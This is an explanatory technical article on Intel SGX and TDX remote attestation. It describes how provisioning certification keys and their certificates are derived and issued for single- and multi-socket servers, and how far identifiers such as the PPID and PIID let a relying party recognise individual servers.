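# Intel SGX and TDX provisioning certificates: how server attestation is verified and whether it identifies individual servers

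## What remote attestation is and why Intel certifies a key for each server

Remote attestation lets someone check from a distance what software a computer is running and whether its processor shields that software from the rest of the machine. Intel builds it into its server processors as part of two security features, Software Guard Extensions (SGX) and Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). A server with either feature can produce a signed statement about the software in a protected area, and anyone who receives the statement can check the signature against certificates from Intel. Intel certifies a key for each server to show that the hardware is genuine, but that key might also reveal which server it is.

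### What SGX and TDX protect

When a hospital processes its records on an ordinary rented cloud server, the operator's administrators can read whatever is in memory. So can an intruder who takes over the hypervisor, the software that divides one physical server into several virtual machines. *Supporting Intel SGX on Multi-Package Platforms* (Johnson, Makaram and colleagues, 2021), a paper by Intel engineers, reports that cloud companies want to host other people's workloads without having access to them, and to tell customers that they need not trust the company with their data.

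SGX, which Intel introduced in 2015, protects an enclave, a region of a program's memory that the processor shields from all other software, including the operating system. The processor encrypts the enclave's contents before sending them to main memory. A developer typically decides which parts of an application go into the enclave. TDX came later, with the 4th generation of Intel's Xeon Scalable server processors. It protects a whole virtual machine, called a trust domain, and the hypervisor is outside the protected area.

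An operator can still deny a trust domain computing time or shut it down, according to *Intel TDX Demystified*, a 2023 analysis from IBM Research by Cheng, Ozga and colleagues. Intel's threat model for TDX also excludes some physical attacks, such as manipulating the chip's power supply. The customer also has to trust Intel, which designs the processors, signs the critical software components and runs the service that supplies the certificates.

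### What a quote contains

The signed statement is called a quote. Its main contents are measurements, which are cryptographic hashes that change if even one bit of the measured software changes. For an enclave, the quote contains a measurement of the enclave's code, the identity of whoever signed that code, and a flag that shows whether the enclave is running in debug mode. For a trust domain, one measurement covers the initial contents of the virtual machine, including its firmware, and four registers can record what the machine loads afterwards, such as the operating system kernel. Both kinds of quote also contain security version numbers, which Intel raises when it fixes a flaw in a component.

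The quote also contains a 64-byte field that the software inside the protected area can fill as it likes. The party asking for the quote often supplies a random number for this field, so that an old quote cannot pass for a new one. The field can also hold the hash of an encryption key. Knauth, Steiner and colleagues (2018) used it this way in *Integrating Intel SGX Remote Attestation with Transport Layer Security* to ensure that an encrypted connection ends inside the enclave and not at another program that forwards the enclave's quote.

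A quote begins as a report, which the processor authenticates with a secret key that never leaves the chip. Other software on the same machine can have the processor check the report, but a remote party cannot. Intel therefore provides the quoting enclave, which checks the report locally and signs it with a key whose signatures anyone can verify. TDX uses the same mechanism, so a TDX server must also have SGX enabled.

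A signature alone does not prove that a quote came from protected hardware, because a dishonest operator could write a program that puts the expected measurements into a correctly formatted quote and signs it with a newly made key. Cheng and colleagues count this among the attacks that TDX has to withstand, because a customer who accepts the forgery will send secrets to the attacker. The customer needs evidence that the signing key belongs to a real Intel processor. Intel can supply that evidence because it puts secret keys into each processor during manufacture and can recognise keys derived from them.

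### Signatures, certificates and revocation

A digital signature uses two mathematically related numbers, a private key and a public key. The signer keeps the private key secret and uses it to compute a signature over a message. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature fits the message, but cannot feasibly work out the private key. Intel's current scheme uses a standard algorithm, the Elliptic Curve Digital Signature Algorithm (ECDSA). A valid signature shows that the holder of the private key signed the message, but not who the holder is.

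Certificates fill that gap. A certificate is a small file in which an issuer states that a public key belongs to a certain subject. The issuer signs the file. The usual format, X.509, has fields for the subject's name, the public key and the period of validity, and companies can add their own. Intel uses X.509 certificates to tie a key to a server platform, much as websites use them to tie a key to a domain name, and puts details of the platform in the additional fields.

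Certificate authorities issue the certificates. The one at the top is the root authority, which a verifier has to decide in advance to trust. The root can sign certificates for intermediate authorities, which issue certificates on its behalf. Web browsers trust hundreds of authorities, as Knauth and colleagues note, and some are more trustworthy than others. Someone checking an Intel quote relies on a single root, which belongs to Intel.

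Sometimes a key becomes unsafe while its certificate is still valid, for example because an attacker has extracted the private key. The authority then adds the certificate to a revocation list, a signed list that verifiers download and check. An old copy of the list won't include recent revocations. Intel's *Infrastructure Setup*, a guide for companies that run TDX servers, tells them to refresh their revocation lists and other verification data at least every 30 days.

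### The parties and the chain

Attestation involves four parties. Intel makes the processors and issues the certificates. The server operator, such as a cloud company, installs the machines, turns on SGX and TDX, and obtains their certificates. The workload owner is the customer whose software runs in the enclave or trust domain. The relying party receives a quote and decides whether to trust it. The workload owner is often also the relying party, as when the hospital checks its own trust domain before sending patient records to it, but a business partner or regulator could also ask for a quote.

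The server makes the lower part of the chain itself. Cheng and colleagues describe how the quoting enclave generates an attestation key pair and sends the public half to another Intel-signed enclave on the same machine, the provisioning certification enclave (PCE). The PCE confirms that the request comes from a legitimate quoting enclave on that platform. It then signs the public half with the provisioning certification key (PCK), a signing key specific to one platform at one security patch level. Intel issues a certificate for the PCK, which links the server's keys to Intel's.

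| Key | Where it is used | What it signs |
|---|---|---|
| Intel root key | At Intel | The intermediate authority's certificate |
| Intermediate authority's key | At Intel | The PCK certificate |
| PCK | On the server, by the PCE | The public half of the attestation key |
| Attestation key | On the server, by the quoting enclave | The quote |

A relying party checks that each signature in the table is valid and that the first certificate is Intel's root certificate. If any check fails, the relying party cannot trust the quote, even if its contents look plausible.

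If Intel put the same signing key in every processor, an attacker who extracted it from one machine could forge quotes for all of them, and Intel could respond only by revoking every server at once. With a separate key for each platform, Intel can revoke the compromised key and leave the others valid. Intel therefore has a practical reason to certify servers individually even if nobody wants to identify them.

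### From anonymous signatures to ordinary ones

Intel originally used Enhanced Privacy ID (EPID), a form of group signature, for SGX attestation because the first SGX processors went into personal computers, where a key unique to the machine would let online services track its owner. Brickell and Li developed EPID at Intel for an earlier kind of security chip, several years before SGX (*Enhanced Privacy ID*, 2007). Every member of a group has a different private key, but one public key verifies all their signatures. A verifier can confirm that some member of the group signed a message, but neither the verifier nor the issuer of the keys can tell which member signed it, or whether two signatures came from the same member.

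Brickell and Li illustrate this with a driver's licence that contains a chip. A restaurant could confirm that a guest holds a valid licence and is of legal age. If the guest came back the next evening, the restaurant could not tell that it was seeing the same licence.

Anonymity makes revocation harder because an authority cannot list a signer it cannot identify. In Brickell and Li's scheme, the authority can list the suspicious signature instead. Each time members sign, they must then prove, without revealing who they are, that their key did not produce that signature. A system can therefore revoke a single compromised machine without identifying it, but this requires much more complicated cryptography than a list of certificates does.

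EPID's anonymity in SGX had exceptions. Each quote contained the number of the signer's group. According to Intel's documentation for its attestation service, a company that registered with the service could also choose "linkable" signatures. The company then received a pseudonym with each result, and if two quotes from one group had the same pseudonym, the same private key had signed both. Swami (2017), in *SGX Remote Attestation Is Not Sufficient*, examined how SGX used the group signatures and reported largely negative results about the anonymity guarantees.

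EPID also required a relying party to send each quote to Intel's attestation service, which checked it and returned a signed verdict. According to Intel's *An update on 3rd Party Attestation* (2018), large companies consistently asked to build their own attestation services. In December 2018 Intel announced Data Center Attestation Primitives (DCAP), a set of software and formats that uses ordinary ECDSA keys and the certificate chain above. Because a PCK certificate stays valid for years, an operator can fetch it once and store it, and a relying party can check quotes without contacting Intel each time.

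Intel's orientation guide to DCAP lists four reasons for the new design:

- Some operators run large parts of their networks where internet services are out of reach.
- Some are reluctant to leave decisions about trust to an outside company.
- Some distributed applications, such as peer-to-peer networks, work better without a single point of verification.
- Some environments have requirements that conflict with the privacy that EPID provides.

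Only the last reason bears on identifying servers. Intel's current web page on attestation, *Strengthen Enclave Trust with Attestation*, states more bluntly that some providers need to "prevent platform anonymity where it is not permitted." Neither list gives an example of such a provider or of a rule against anonymity. Preventing anonymity was probably not the main motive. A support article that Intel last reviewed in 2022 attributes the move away from EPID primarily to data centre customers who wanted more control and less reliance on Intel's infrastructure. Knauth and colleagues, who worked at Intel Labs, wrote that EPID's privacy properties are unnecessary in data centres, which is a weaker claim than that they are a problem there.

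Under EPID, Intel's service received every quote for checking, and the relying party could not tell machines apart unless it had chosen linkable signatures. Under DCAP, Intel no longer needs to see the quotes, but the relying party sees a certificate chain that includes a key unique to one platform. DCAP also changed who controls access to the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), an identifier that stays the same across security updates and that Intel's certificate service uses to find a platform's certificates. Intel previously decided which enclaves could read the PPID, partly to prevent abuse where privacy matters. According to Intel, the platform's owner decides this on servers built for DCAP.

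Intel shut down its EPID attestation service on 2 April 2025. Intel's *SGX Attestation Service Utilizing EPID* explains that many of the products that used it were past the end of their servicing lifetimes. DCAP is now the only remote attestation that Intel supports for SGX. It first ran on servers with Xeon E processors, which are for small single-socket machines. The 3rd generation of Xeon Scalable processors and all later Scalable generations support DCAP and have never supported EPID, and Intel's current page also lists the newer Xeon 6. TDX also uses DCAP and is available on the 4th and 5th generations of Xeon Scalable and on Xeon 6.

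The mechanism may change again for TDX. In June 2026, Intel engineers posted proposed code to the Linux kernel mailing list, titled *Enable DICE-based TDX Quoting Extension*. It would let the TDX module, the Intel-signed software that manages trust domains, produce quotes directly. The design would replace the SGX-based part of the process with DICE (Device Identifier Composition Engine), a standard framework for layered attestation evidence.

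### Does the chain identify individual servers?

Johnson and colleagues describe the PCK as unique to each processor package in a single-socket server, so a relying party that sees the same PCK certificate twice can conclude that both quotes came from the same platform. Recognising a machine this way does not by itself reveal which machine it is, who owns it or where it is. Intel claims only that a valid certificate chain guarantees that a genuine Intel processor generated the quote.

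How much further one can go depends on the server, on what its operator discloses and on what other records exist. Five questions make the cases comparable:

- Which identifier is used? A PCK certificate contains several, and some describe a type of platform that thousands of servers share.
- Who assigns it? It may come from Intel, from the server itself when it first starts, or from the owner.
- Who can read it? Some identifiers are visible to anyone who receives a quote, while others stay with Intel or the operator.
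- How long does it last? A security update, a reset or a replacement processor may bring a new one.
- What does it prove? Evidence that a processor is genuine is easier to get than evidence that a particular company owns the server or that it stands in a particular building.

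## A single-socket server: how its key is made and what its certificate says

The simplest case is a server with one processor package, such as a small machine with a Xeon E. That package contains everything SGX needs, including the secret keys, so for attestation the package and the platform are the same thing. Johnson and colleagues describe this arrangement for the Xeon E3 line. It is less clear whether Intel treats a larger Xeon Scalable server the same way when only one of its sockets holds a processor.

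### The root keys in the processor

Each SGX processor leaves the factory with two secret root keys in its fuses, tiny circuit elements that can be set only once. The provisioning root key is the starting point for attestation, and the sealing root key helps protect data that enclaves store outside the processor.

According to enclaive, a company that sells confidential computing products, Intel generates each provisioning root key at random on a hardware security module, a tamper-resistant device for handling keys. The module is in Intel's offline Key Generation Facility. Intel keeps a database of the keys and delivers them to its factories, which put them into the fuses. It also derives values from each key and sends them to its online servers, presumably so that those servers do not have to hold the root keys.

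Each processor generates its own sealing root key during production, and Intel aims to erase every trace of that key from the production line. Intel's copy of the provisioning root key should therefore not let Intel decrypt the data that a customer's enclave has sealed.

The copy lets Intel compute the server's private signing key, so Intel, or a thief with access to its database, could forge a quote that appears to come from that server. According to Sharemind's *Intel SGX® Remote Attestation*, part of the documentation for a data analysis system that runs on SGX, a relying party must, among other things, trust Intel to store its copies securely and use them only in the ways it has documented.

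### From the root key to the PCK

No software can read the root key, not even software that Intel has signed. The provisioning certification enclave (PCE) can only request keys that the processor computes from it. To obtain the provisioning certification key (PCK), the PCE and the processor go through four steps:

1. The PCE runs a processor instruction called EGETKEY and requests a provisioning key for a particular patch level.
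2. The processor checks that the enclave has permission to use provisioning keys, and that the requested level is no higher than the level the machine is actually running.
3. The processor computes a 128-bit provisioning key from a secret that originates in the fuses, the identity of whoever signed the enclave, the enclave's product number and attributes, and the version numbers in the request.
4. The PCE turns this provisioning key into an ECDSA key pair. The private half is the PCK.

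The third step uses AES-CMAC, a standard function that combines a secret key with other data. Nobody can predict the output without the key, and changing any of the data produces an unrelated output. Nothing in the procedure is random, so the PCE gets the same PCK each time it repeats the request and does not need to store it.

Enclaves from other signers cannot obtain the PCK because the key depends on the signer's identity. Anyone can write an enclave that imitates the PCE, but they cannot sign it with Intel's key. As Sharemind explains, the processor always uses the real signer's identity to calculate the key, so the imitation gets a different key, for which Intel has issued no certificate.

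The patch level consists of two security version numbers. CPUSVN is a 16-byte value that covers the processor's microcode (low-level instructions that Intel can update) and related firmware. PCESVN is the version of the PCE. If Intel fixes a flaw in the PCE and raises PCESVN from 10 to 11, the updated server can request a PCK calculated with 11, which has no visible relation to the old PCK.

An updated server can derive keys for older levels, but a server without the update cannot derive the key for the newer level because the processor rejects the request in the second step. A signature made with the PCK for a given level therefore shows that the platform has at least the updates for that level, unless someone has extracted the key.

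### How Intel certifies a key it never receives

Intel can issue a certificate for a single-package SGX server without receiving a public key from it. Intel knows every input to the calculation of the server's PCK: it has the provisioning root key, it signed the PCE, and it assigns the version numbers of its own updates. Johnson and colleagues describe how Intel derives each package's PCK from its copy of the root key and issues a certificate for it. To get a certificate for a website, by contrast, a server normally generates a key pair and sends the public half to a certificate authority, which then checks that the applicant controls the domain.

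The server and Intel thus derive the same key pair independently. A counterfeit processor's root key would not be in Intel's database, so no key it derived would match a certificate. Intel does not need to inspect the server, know who bought it or wait until someone turns it on.

Each patch level has its own PCK, so one server has several certificates. Intel's documentation for its Provisioning Certification Service (PCS), the online source of the certificates, describes a request that returns certificates for all the patch levels that Intel has configured for a platform. Each certificate contains a stable identifier, so a relying party can tell that they belong to one machine, which it could not do from the public keys alone.

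### Why the PPID survives updates

That identifier is the Platform Provisioning ID (PPID), a 16-byte value that the PCE also generates. The PCE can keep it the same when the version numbers rise because the processor can compute provisioning keys for older levels as well as the current one.

For each patch level v, the processor returns a provisioning key, K(v), to the PCE. The PCE derives the PCK from K(v) at the patch level it needs, so a new level produces a new PCK. For the PPID, Intel's published PCE code always requests K(0), with both version numbers set to zero, and then applies AES-CMAC again to produce the 16-byte PPID. Updates do not change K(0). Nobody can recover the root key from the PPID.

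The one exception to this stability is that a different version of the PCE might calculate the PPID differently, which would give the same processor a new PPID. Intel tracks this with a two-byte number assigned to the PCE, called the PCE-ID. According to a header file in an Apache Software Foundation code repository, the PCE-ID changes when a change to the PCE would alter the PPID on the same platform. Certificate requests to Intel therefore include both the PCE-ID and the PPID.

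A single-package server also keeps the same PPID when it is sold, and the same PCK at any given patch level. Before passing on a machine, an owner can change an SGX value called the owner epoch so that the next owner cannot recover the old sealing keys. The processor leaves this value out of provisioning keys because Intel must be able to calculate them too.

Strictly, the PPID identifies the processor, not the rest of the server. An operator can replace the motherboard, memory and disks, or ship the server to another country, without changing the PPID. If the operator moves the processor to another single-socket server, the PPID moves with it.

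### How the server gets its certificate

The server must send Intel its PPID to obtain its certificates. The PCE encrypts the PPID before releasing it, because the operating system can observe the ordinary software that carries it to the network. The encryption function takes a public key as an input, and for requests to the PCS this is an RSA key whose private half Intel holds. The encrypted PPID is 384 bytes long, according to Intel's design guide for certificate caches. The PPID itself is 16 bytes.

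The PCS documentation requires this encryption but doesn't explain why. The reason is probably privacy, because the PPID is in effect a permanent serial number. Encryption prevents the software that carries the PPID, and anyone watching the network, from reading it.

This protection ends when the PCK certificate arrives, because the PPID is a mandatory field in every PCK certificate and Intel does not encrypt it there. The operator can then read the PPID, and so can anyone who later receives the certificate with a quote.

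A single-socket server can request its certificates from Intel without registering first. It can send its encrypted PPID and PCE-ID to receive certificates for all configured patch levels. If it also sends its CPUSVN and PCESVN, it receives only the certificate for the highest level its patches support. A subscription key is optional. Intel limits the rate of requests with or without a key, and requesters without one share a single limit. A request without a key does not name the server's owner, but Intel's service necessarily receives the network address it came from.

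Many data centres place a caching server (PCCS) between their machines and Intel. In one of its modes, the cache contacts Intel when a server it does not recognise requests a certificate. It downloads all of that server's certificates, selects the one that best matches the server's patches and stores the full set. In this case, Intel sees the cache's address. Johnson and colleagues note that cloud companies can also download certificates in bulk, so their servers never communicate with Intel while running.

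The cache indexes its records by another 16-byte value, the QE-ID. Intel's guide to multi-package attestation describes the QE-ID as the default platform identifier for retrieving certificates, but not as a hardware identifier, because the quoting enclave generates it. An operator with such a cache has a list of its servers by QE-ID, each linked to certificates that contain the PPID.

### The certificate hierarchy

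Intel's *SGX PCK Certificate and Certificate Revocation List Profile Specification* (2020) sets out the format of the certificates. The hierarchy has one root certificate authority (CA) and two intermediate CAs. A separate certificate covers the data that Intel publishes about patch levels.

| Certificate | Issuer | Validity | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| SGX Root CA | Itself | Until 31 December 2049 | Issues the two intermediate certificates and the TCB signing certificate |
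| PCK Processor CA | Root CA | About 15 years | Issues PCK certificates for single-package platforms |
| PCK Platform CA | Root CA | About 15 years | Issues PCK certificates for multi-package platforms |
| TCB signing | Root CA | About 7 years | Verifies Intel's signed data about patch levels, for both kinds of platform |
| PCK | Processor CA or Platform CA | About 7 years | Ties the public half of a PCK to a platform at one patch level |

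TCB stands for trusted computing base, the hardware, firmware and software that must work correctly for the system to be secure. The PCK certificate records which versions of these components the platform has, and a verifier can use the data signed under the TCB signing certificate to check whether those versions are current. Intel can therefore declare a patch level out of date without reissuing the certificates of every server at that level.

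The intermediate authorities can issue PCK certificates but cannot create authorities below themselves. The root and each intermediate authority publish their own revocation lists. A relying party can tell from the issuer name "Processor CA" alone that the server is a single-package platform.

The seven-year validity period applies to the certificate, not the key. The PCK is calculated without using a date, so Intel could issue a new certificate for the same public key when the old one expires.

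### What the certificate contains

Every PCK certificate has the same subject, so the subject field can't be used to tell servers apart. It contains the name "Intel SGX PCK Certificate" and the organisation, Intel Corporation in Santa Clara, California. The certificate has no field for the server's owner, location or network name.

Each certificate does have its own serial number, which Intel uses in revocation lists. The serial number belongs to the certificate, however, and one server has a different certificate for each patch level. The details that describe the server are in the public key and in Intel's additional fields, or extensions. All single-package certificates contain these:

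| Field | Size or range | What it describes | Do servers share it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPID | 16 bytes | The individual processor package | No |
| Component SVNs 01 to 16 | 16 numbers from 0 to 255 | Security versions of separate parts of the TCB | Yes, at the same patch level |
| PCESVN | 0 to 65,535 | Security version of the PCE | Yes |
| CPUSVN | 16 bytes | Combined security version of the processor and its firmware | Yes, at the same patch level |
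| PCE-ID | 2 bytes | The version of the PCE that determines how it generates the PPID | Yes |
| FMSPC | 6 bytes | The type of processor and platform | Yes |
| SGX type | 0, 1 or 2 | The kind of memory protection | Yes |

Certificates from the Platform CA also contain a Platform Instance ID (PIID) and three configuration flags, which concern servers with several packages.

The component SVNs break the patch level into parts. An example in Intel's PCS documentation describes some of them for one type of processor. Component 01 is the microcode update that loads early, with the BIOS firmware. Component 02 is a microcode update that the operating system or hypervisor loads later, and component 03 is a module for Intel's Trusted Execution Technology, a separate security feature. Other components have a number but no description. The code in *pckcrt.rs*, a source file from the SGX software company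 Fortanix, builds the CPUSVN by joining the 16 component numbers, one byte each, so the CPUSVN in a certificate repeats those numbers in another form.

Intel has revised this format several times. Intel (2018) published revision 1.0 of the specification in November 2018, shortly before it announced DCAP. Revision 1.4, from March 2020, defines two values for the SGX type, 0 for "Standard" and 1 for "Scalable". Revision 1.5 adds the value 2, for "Scalable with Integrity". According to comments in Fortanix's code, machines of type 1 protect only the confidentiality of enclave memory, while machines of type 2 also protect its integrity, meaning they can detect certain changes to the encrypted contents.

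*support optionally validating SGXType*, a change proposed on GitHub to Google's library for checking TDX quotes, describes a slightly different distinction for TDX. Type 1 means "logical" integrity, which is designed to stop other software on the host from accessing the protected memory. Type 2 means "cryptographic" integrity, which adds a 28-bit authentication code and can also detect some hardware attacks. The developer could not find an Intel document that directly connected the SGX type to the integrity setting, so they generated a quote on one platform of each kind and confirmed that the values differed. The field helps a relying party judge how well a server protects its memory, but many servers have the same value.

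### A sample certificate, decoded

The documentation for the PCS includes a complete sample certificate as a block of encoded text. Decoding it gives these values:

| Field | Value in the sample |
|---|---|
| Issuer | Intel SGX PCK Platform CA |
| Subject | Intel SGX PCK Certificate |
| Valid from | 27 July 2020 |
| Valid until | 27 July 2027 |
| PPID | AE0711A93D4EBCEA177DF9F0C2D2BA08 |
| Component SVNs 01 to 16 | 0, 240, 123, 90, 117, 237, 136, 6, 196, 106, 28, 115, 82, 157, 150, 155 |
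| PCESVN | 19693 |
| CPUSVN | 00F07B5A75ED8806C46A1C73529D969B |
| PCE-ID | 0000 |
| FMSPC | 8FFC0A020000 |
| SGX type | 1 (Scalable) |
| PIID | 38729A2465075A4E00E00BB95AF87CEB |

The PPID, CPUSVN, PCE-ID, FMSPC and PIID are in hexadecimal, with two characters per byte. In the table, each of the CPUSVN's 16 bytes equals the corresponding component SVN. For example, the first four bytes are 00, F0, 7B and 5A, and the first four components are the same values in decimal, 0, 240, 123 and 90.

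The sample certificate's issuer is the Platform CA, so it represents a multi-package platform. For a single-socket server like the one described here, the Processor CA would issue the certificate, which would have no PIID or configuration flags. The other fields would have the same format.

This is probably a test certificate. Its revocation list URL points to a host whose name begins with "pre13", apparently a pre-release system. Its version numbers also look random. The PCESVN is 19693, which is not plausible for a real machine given that Intel's other example in the same documentation has components at 0, 1 and 2. The sample reliably shows what a certificate contains, but not typical values.

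### Recognising a server and recognising its type

The PPID and the FMSPC are easy to confuse because both are short byte strings that describe the platform, and neither changes when it is patched. FMSPC stands for family, model, stepping, platform type and custom SKU. The family and model are Intel's numbers for a processor design, and the stepping is a revision of that design. A SKU is a product version, and the custom SKU part applies to customised processors. Thousands of servers with the same processor can share one FMSPC, and verifiers use it to look up the patch data for that type.

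| | PCK public key | PPID | FMSPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it comes from | Root key and patch level | Root key | Processor design and product version |
| When it changes | With a new patch level or processor | With a new processor, or a PCE that calculates it differently | With a different type of platform |
| What a match between two certificates shows | Same processor at the same patch level | Same processor | Same type of platform |

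If Intel made a customised processor for only one cloud company and gave that processor its own FMSPC, anyone who knew this could infer the company from the certificate. The FMSPC would still not distinguish one of the company's servers from another.

The PPID does distinguish them. Suppose a customer receives one quote from a rented server in March and another in September, after the operator has installed updates. The certificates will probably contain different public keys, but if the PPIDs match, both quotes came from the same processor. Two customers can also compare the PPIDs in their certificates to find out whether they have used the same server. With 2^128 possible values, a chance match is not a realistic concern.

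Neither the certificate nor the PPID in it is secret, so a copy proves nothing about whoever presents it. An impostor can copy another server's certificate but cannot use it to certify an attestation key without that server's PCK.

Matching a PPID to a machine in a particular rack requires a record that links the two. The operator can make one by reading the PPID from each server's certificate and adding it to an inventory, but a relying party has to trust the operator that the inventory is correct.

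## A two-socket server: how it creates its own identity and registers with Intel

A two-socket server has two processor packages, and each comes from the factory with its own root keys. Neither package's keys can represent the whole server, so the packages create a new, shared set when the server first starts with SGX enabled. The server generates these keys at random, so Intel cannot calculate them, and the server has to register with Intel before it can get a PCK certificate.

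### Why two packages need one identity

An operating system moves running programs between processor cores. Moving within one package does not disrupt an enclave, because every core gives it the same keys. If each package in a two-socket server used its own root keys, an enclave could encrypt data on one package and be unable to decrypt it after moving to the other. Johnson and colleagues write that operating systems rely on getting the same keys everywhere and would need complex changes otherwise.

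Intel's engineers ruled out copying one package's root keys to the other, although this would solve the problem. A package's hardware keys are effectively its identity, and the engineers did not want to expose them outside the package. They also required that a package moved to another server stop using the first server's keys, and that a package added to an existing server pass a check before it receives that server's keys.

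### How the packages create the platform keys

Intel calls the procedure "platform establishment". It begins when the BIOS, the firmware that starts the machine, finds no usable keys from an earlier start. Intel does not take part at this stage.

1. The packages open authenticated channels to each other through ordinary memory. They use a Diffie-Hellman exchange, which lets two parties agree on a secret key even if others can read their messages. Each package signs its messages, so an impostor cannot join.
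2. The packages compare their configurations. If these are inconsistent, SGX stays off.
3. The packages generate random 128-bit platform keys, which replace the factory root keys as the starting point for the server's attestation keys.
4. Each package encrypts its own copy of the platform keys, using a key that only it can derive. The result is called a key blob, and the BIOS stores the blobs in flash memory.
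5. The packages produce a signed record for Intel, the platform manifest.

The packages also set up encryption for the link between them, because enclave data crosses it and an attacker with physical access could tap it.

On later starts, each package decrypts its own blob and the server continues with the same platform keys. If one package fails, the other still has its copy. The PCE derives the PCK and the PPID much as it does on a single-package server, but starts from the platform keys. According to Intel's guide to multi-package attestation (2021), each security version of the microcode has a platform key, and an update adds a key without removing the older ones. This is presumably why the PPID can stay the same after an update here too.

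The identity of a two-socket server thus depends on the contents of its flash memory as well as on its processors.

### What the manifest contains and how Intel checks it

Anyone can generate a random key, so Intel uses the platform manifest to check that genuine processors generated this one. The manifest contains information about each package in the server, each package's signature, and the platform keys, which the packages encrypt so that only the registration service can read them. Intel's certificate service accepts manifests of roughly 8 to 56 kilobytes.

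The signatures come from each package's platform registration key (PRK), a 3072-bit RSA key that only the microcode can derive from the package's hardware key. Intel issues a certificate for each package's PRK, and a new one whenever it releases a microcode patch with a higher security version number. Intel's registration service has a database of all these certificates.

Each package also has a processor registration ID (PRID), a unique 128-bit identifier. Intel's guide expands the abbreviation as both "Provisioning Registration ID" and "Platform Registration ID", but the PRID belongs to a single package, not to the platform. The registration service uses the PRID and the patch level to find a package's certificate, which suggests that the PRID stays the same when the patch level changes.

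When a manifest arrives, Intel's Registration Service looks up each package's certificate, verifies the signatures and checks that Intel has not revoked any certificate. It also checks that the packages are compatible and that their arrangement is valid. If any check fails, the service does not record the platform or issue PCK certificates for it. SGX still works on such a server, but nobody can verify this remotely.

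If the checks succeed, the service decrypts the platform keys and calculates the public half of the PCK. Intel can then issue certificates as it does for a single-package server. The service also returns the PPID to whoever sent the manifest.

Intel treats the manifest as sensitive because it contains hardware identifiers that an owner may want to keep from other software. The BIOS makes it available to the host operating system but not, by default, to customers' virtual machines. Intel's setup guide for TDX servers warns operators to store the manifest safely, because the BIOS stops providing it once Intel's retrieval tool has read it. An operator who loses the file has to reset the server's keys to get a new manifest.

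### Why a platform has only one registration service

Anyone with the platform keys can forge the server's quotes, just as anyone with the factory root key can forge those of a single-package server. Johnson and colleagues say that a platform can have only one registration server at a time because registration exposes these keys. If two services had the keys, a relying party would presumably have to trust both.

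The server enforces this through encryption. The BIOS gives the microcode the public key of one registration service, and the packages encrypt the platform keys with it. Intel's service is the default and the only one Intel's guide names, although the design allows for another. The owner can choose a different service only while SGX is disabled. The BIOS then deletes the key blobs and manifests, and the packages create new platform keys at the next start with SGX enabled. A server therefore cannot keep its identity when it changes registration services.

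### Direct and indirect registration

An operator can register a server in two ways, which differ mainly in what Intel keeps.

In direct registration, the operator sends the manifest straight to the Registration Service. Intel provides a program that does this when the operating system starts, but it is off by default. The operator can also copy the manifest to any computer with internet access and send it from there with one command. Intel stores the platform keys, so it can calculate the server's PCKs later without asking for the manifest again.

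In indirect registration, the operator includes the manifest in a certificate request to the PCS. The PCS passes it to the Registration Service, which uses the platform keys to derive the PCK and then discards them. According to Intel's documentation, the Registration Service still stores "standard platform metadata".

| | Direct registration | Indirect registration |
|---|---|---|
| Where the operator sends the manifest | Registration Service | PCS, often through the operator's own caching server |
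| What Intel keeps | The manifest, including the encrypted platform keys | Platform metadata, but not the platform keys |
| CachedKeys flag in the certificate | True | False |
| What a later certificate request must include | The PPID or the manifest | The manifest |

The first registration method stays in effect for as long as the server has the same platform keys. If an operator registers a server indirectly and later tries direct registration, Intel's service returns an error. If the direct registration came first, the operator can still request certificates with the manifest, but Intel keeps the keys and the flag remains true.

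A relying party can use the CachedKeys flag to see whether Intel still has the keys from which it could calculate the server's signing key. This matters if the relying party worries about a break-in at Intel or a government ordering Intel to forge a quote. The protection is limited because, even in indirect registration, Intel receives the platform keys each time it processes the manifest, and the relying party has to trust Intel to discard them. The platform keys alone would not let Intel read data that enclaves have sealed on the server, because the sealing keys also depend on another value unique to the platform.

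### The PIID and the Dynamic Platform flag

The certificate of a registered server contains the PPID and a second 16-byte identifier, the Platform Instance ID (PIID). Intel's certificate specification defines the PIID as a unique identifier of the platform instance. A platform instance is the server with one particular set of platform keys. The packages create a new instance each time they go through platform establishment. The PIID does not change with the patch level.

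On a single-package server the PPID identifies the processor, but on a two-socket server it too identifies the platform instance. The specification does not explain why a certificate needs both. In practice, the PIID is easier to read. *Platform Ownership Endorsements*, by the Intel forum moderator Benny_Intel, describes a tool that extracts PIIDs from manifests, PCK certificates and quotes, so an operator can find a server's PIID before registering it. Calculating the PPID from a manifest, however, requires the platform keys, which only the registration service can decrypt. Intel also chose the PIID for its proposed ownership endorsements, which *A CoRIM Profile for Intel Platform Ownership Endorsements (POE)* (Bronk, Zmijewski and Beaney, 2026) defines as signed statements that a platform instance belongs to a named owner.

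The same tool extracts PRIDs only from manifests, so a relying party that receives a quote can tell which platform instance produced it but not which processors are in the server.

Certificates for registered servers also contain three yes-or-no flags. One is CachedKeys, and another shows whether simultaneous multithreading, which lets one core run two or more threads at once, is on. The third, Dynamic Platform, shows whether the owner can add packages after registration. If this flag is true, the server may contain a processor that was not there when Intel first checked the manifest, although Intel will have checked the new one separately.

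### Adding, replacing and moving processors

Suppose one of the two processors fails and a technician replaces it. The new processor has no key blob for this server, so it cannot read the platform keys. The BIOS detects this, switches SGX off and writes a short request that identifies the new processor. The operator sends the request to Intel's Registration Service, which requires a subscription key for this step but not for direct registration.

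Intel checks that it has a valid certificate for the new processor and that the processor is compatible with the platform. It then returns a platform membership certificate, which contains the processor's public registration key. After a restart, the remaining processor verifies this certificate and a signature from the new processor, then shares the platform keys with it. The server keeps the same platform keys, and therefore the same PPID, even though one of its two processors is new.

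If the technician later replaced the other processor in the same way, the server would keep its identity even though none of its original processors remained. Intel's documents do not cover this case, but this result follows from the procedure.

Owners who do not want this procedure can turn it off in the BIOS. The packages then create a new set of platform keys whenever a new processor is installed, and the server has to register again as a new instance. Large data centres may want to turn the procedure off because many of them set up servers without internet access, and with the procedure on, a server needs a response from Intel before it can turn SGX back on.

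Removing a processor, or swapping the two between sockets, does not change the platform keys. If a processor moves to another server, its key blob stays in the first server's flash memory. In the second server, the processor either joins the existing platform with Intel's approval or becomes part of a newly created one. It keeps its PRID but not the PPID and PIID of its former server.

### What a factory reset changes

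The BIOS setting SGX Factory Reset deletes all the key blobs, so at the next start the packages create new random platform keys and a new manifest. Intel's current web edition of the multi-package guide describes this as useful for "waterfalling/recycling", which apparently means passing older servers on to another use. The guide allows the same set of processors to go through the process several times and does not mention a limit.

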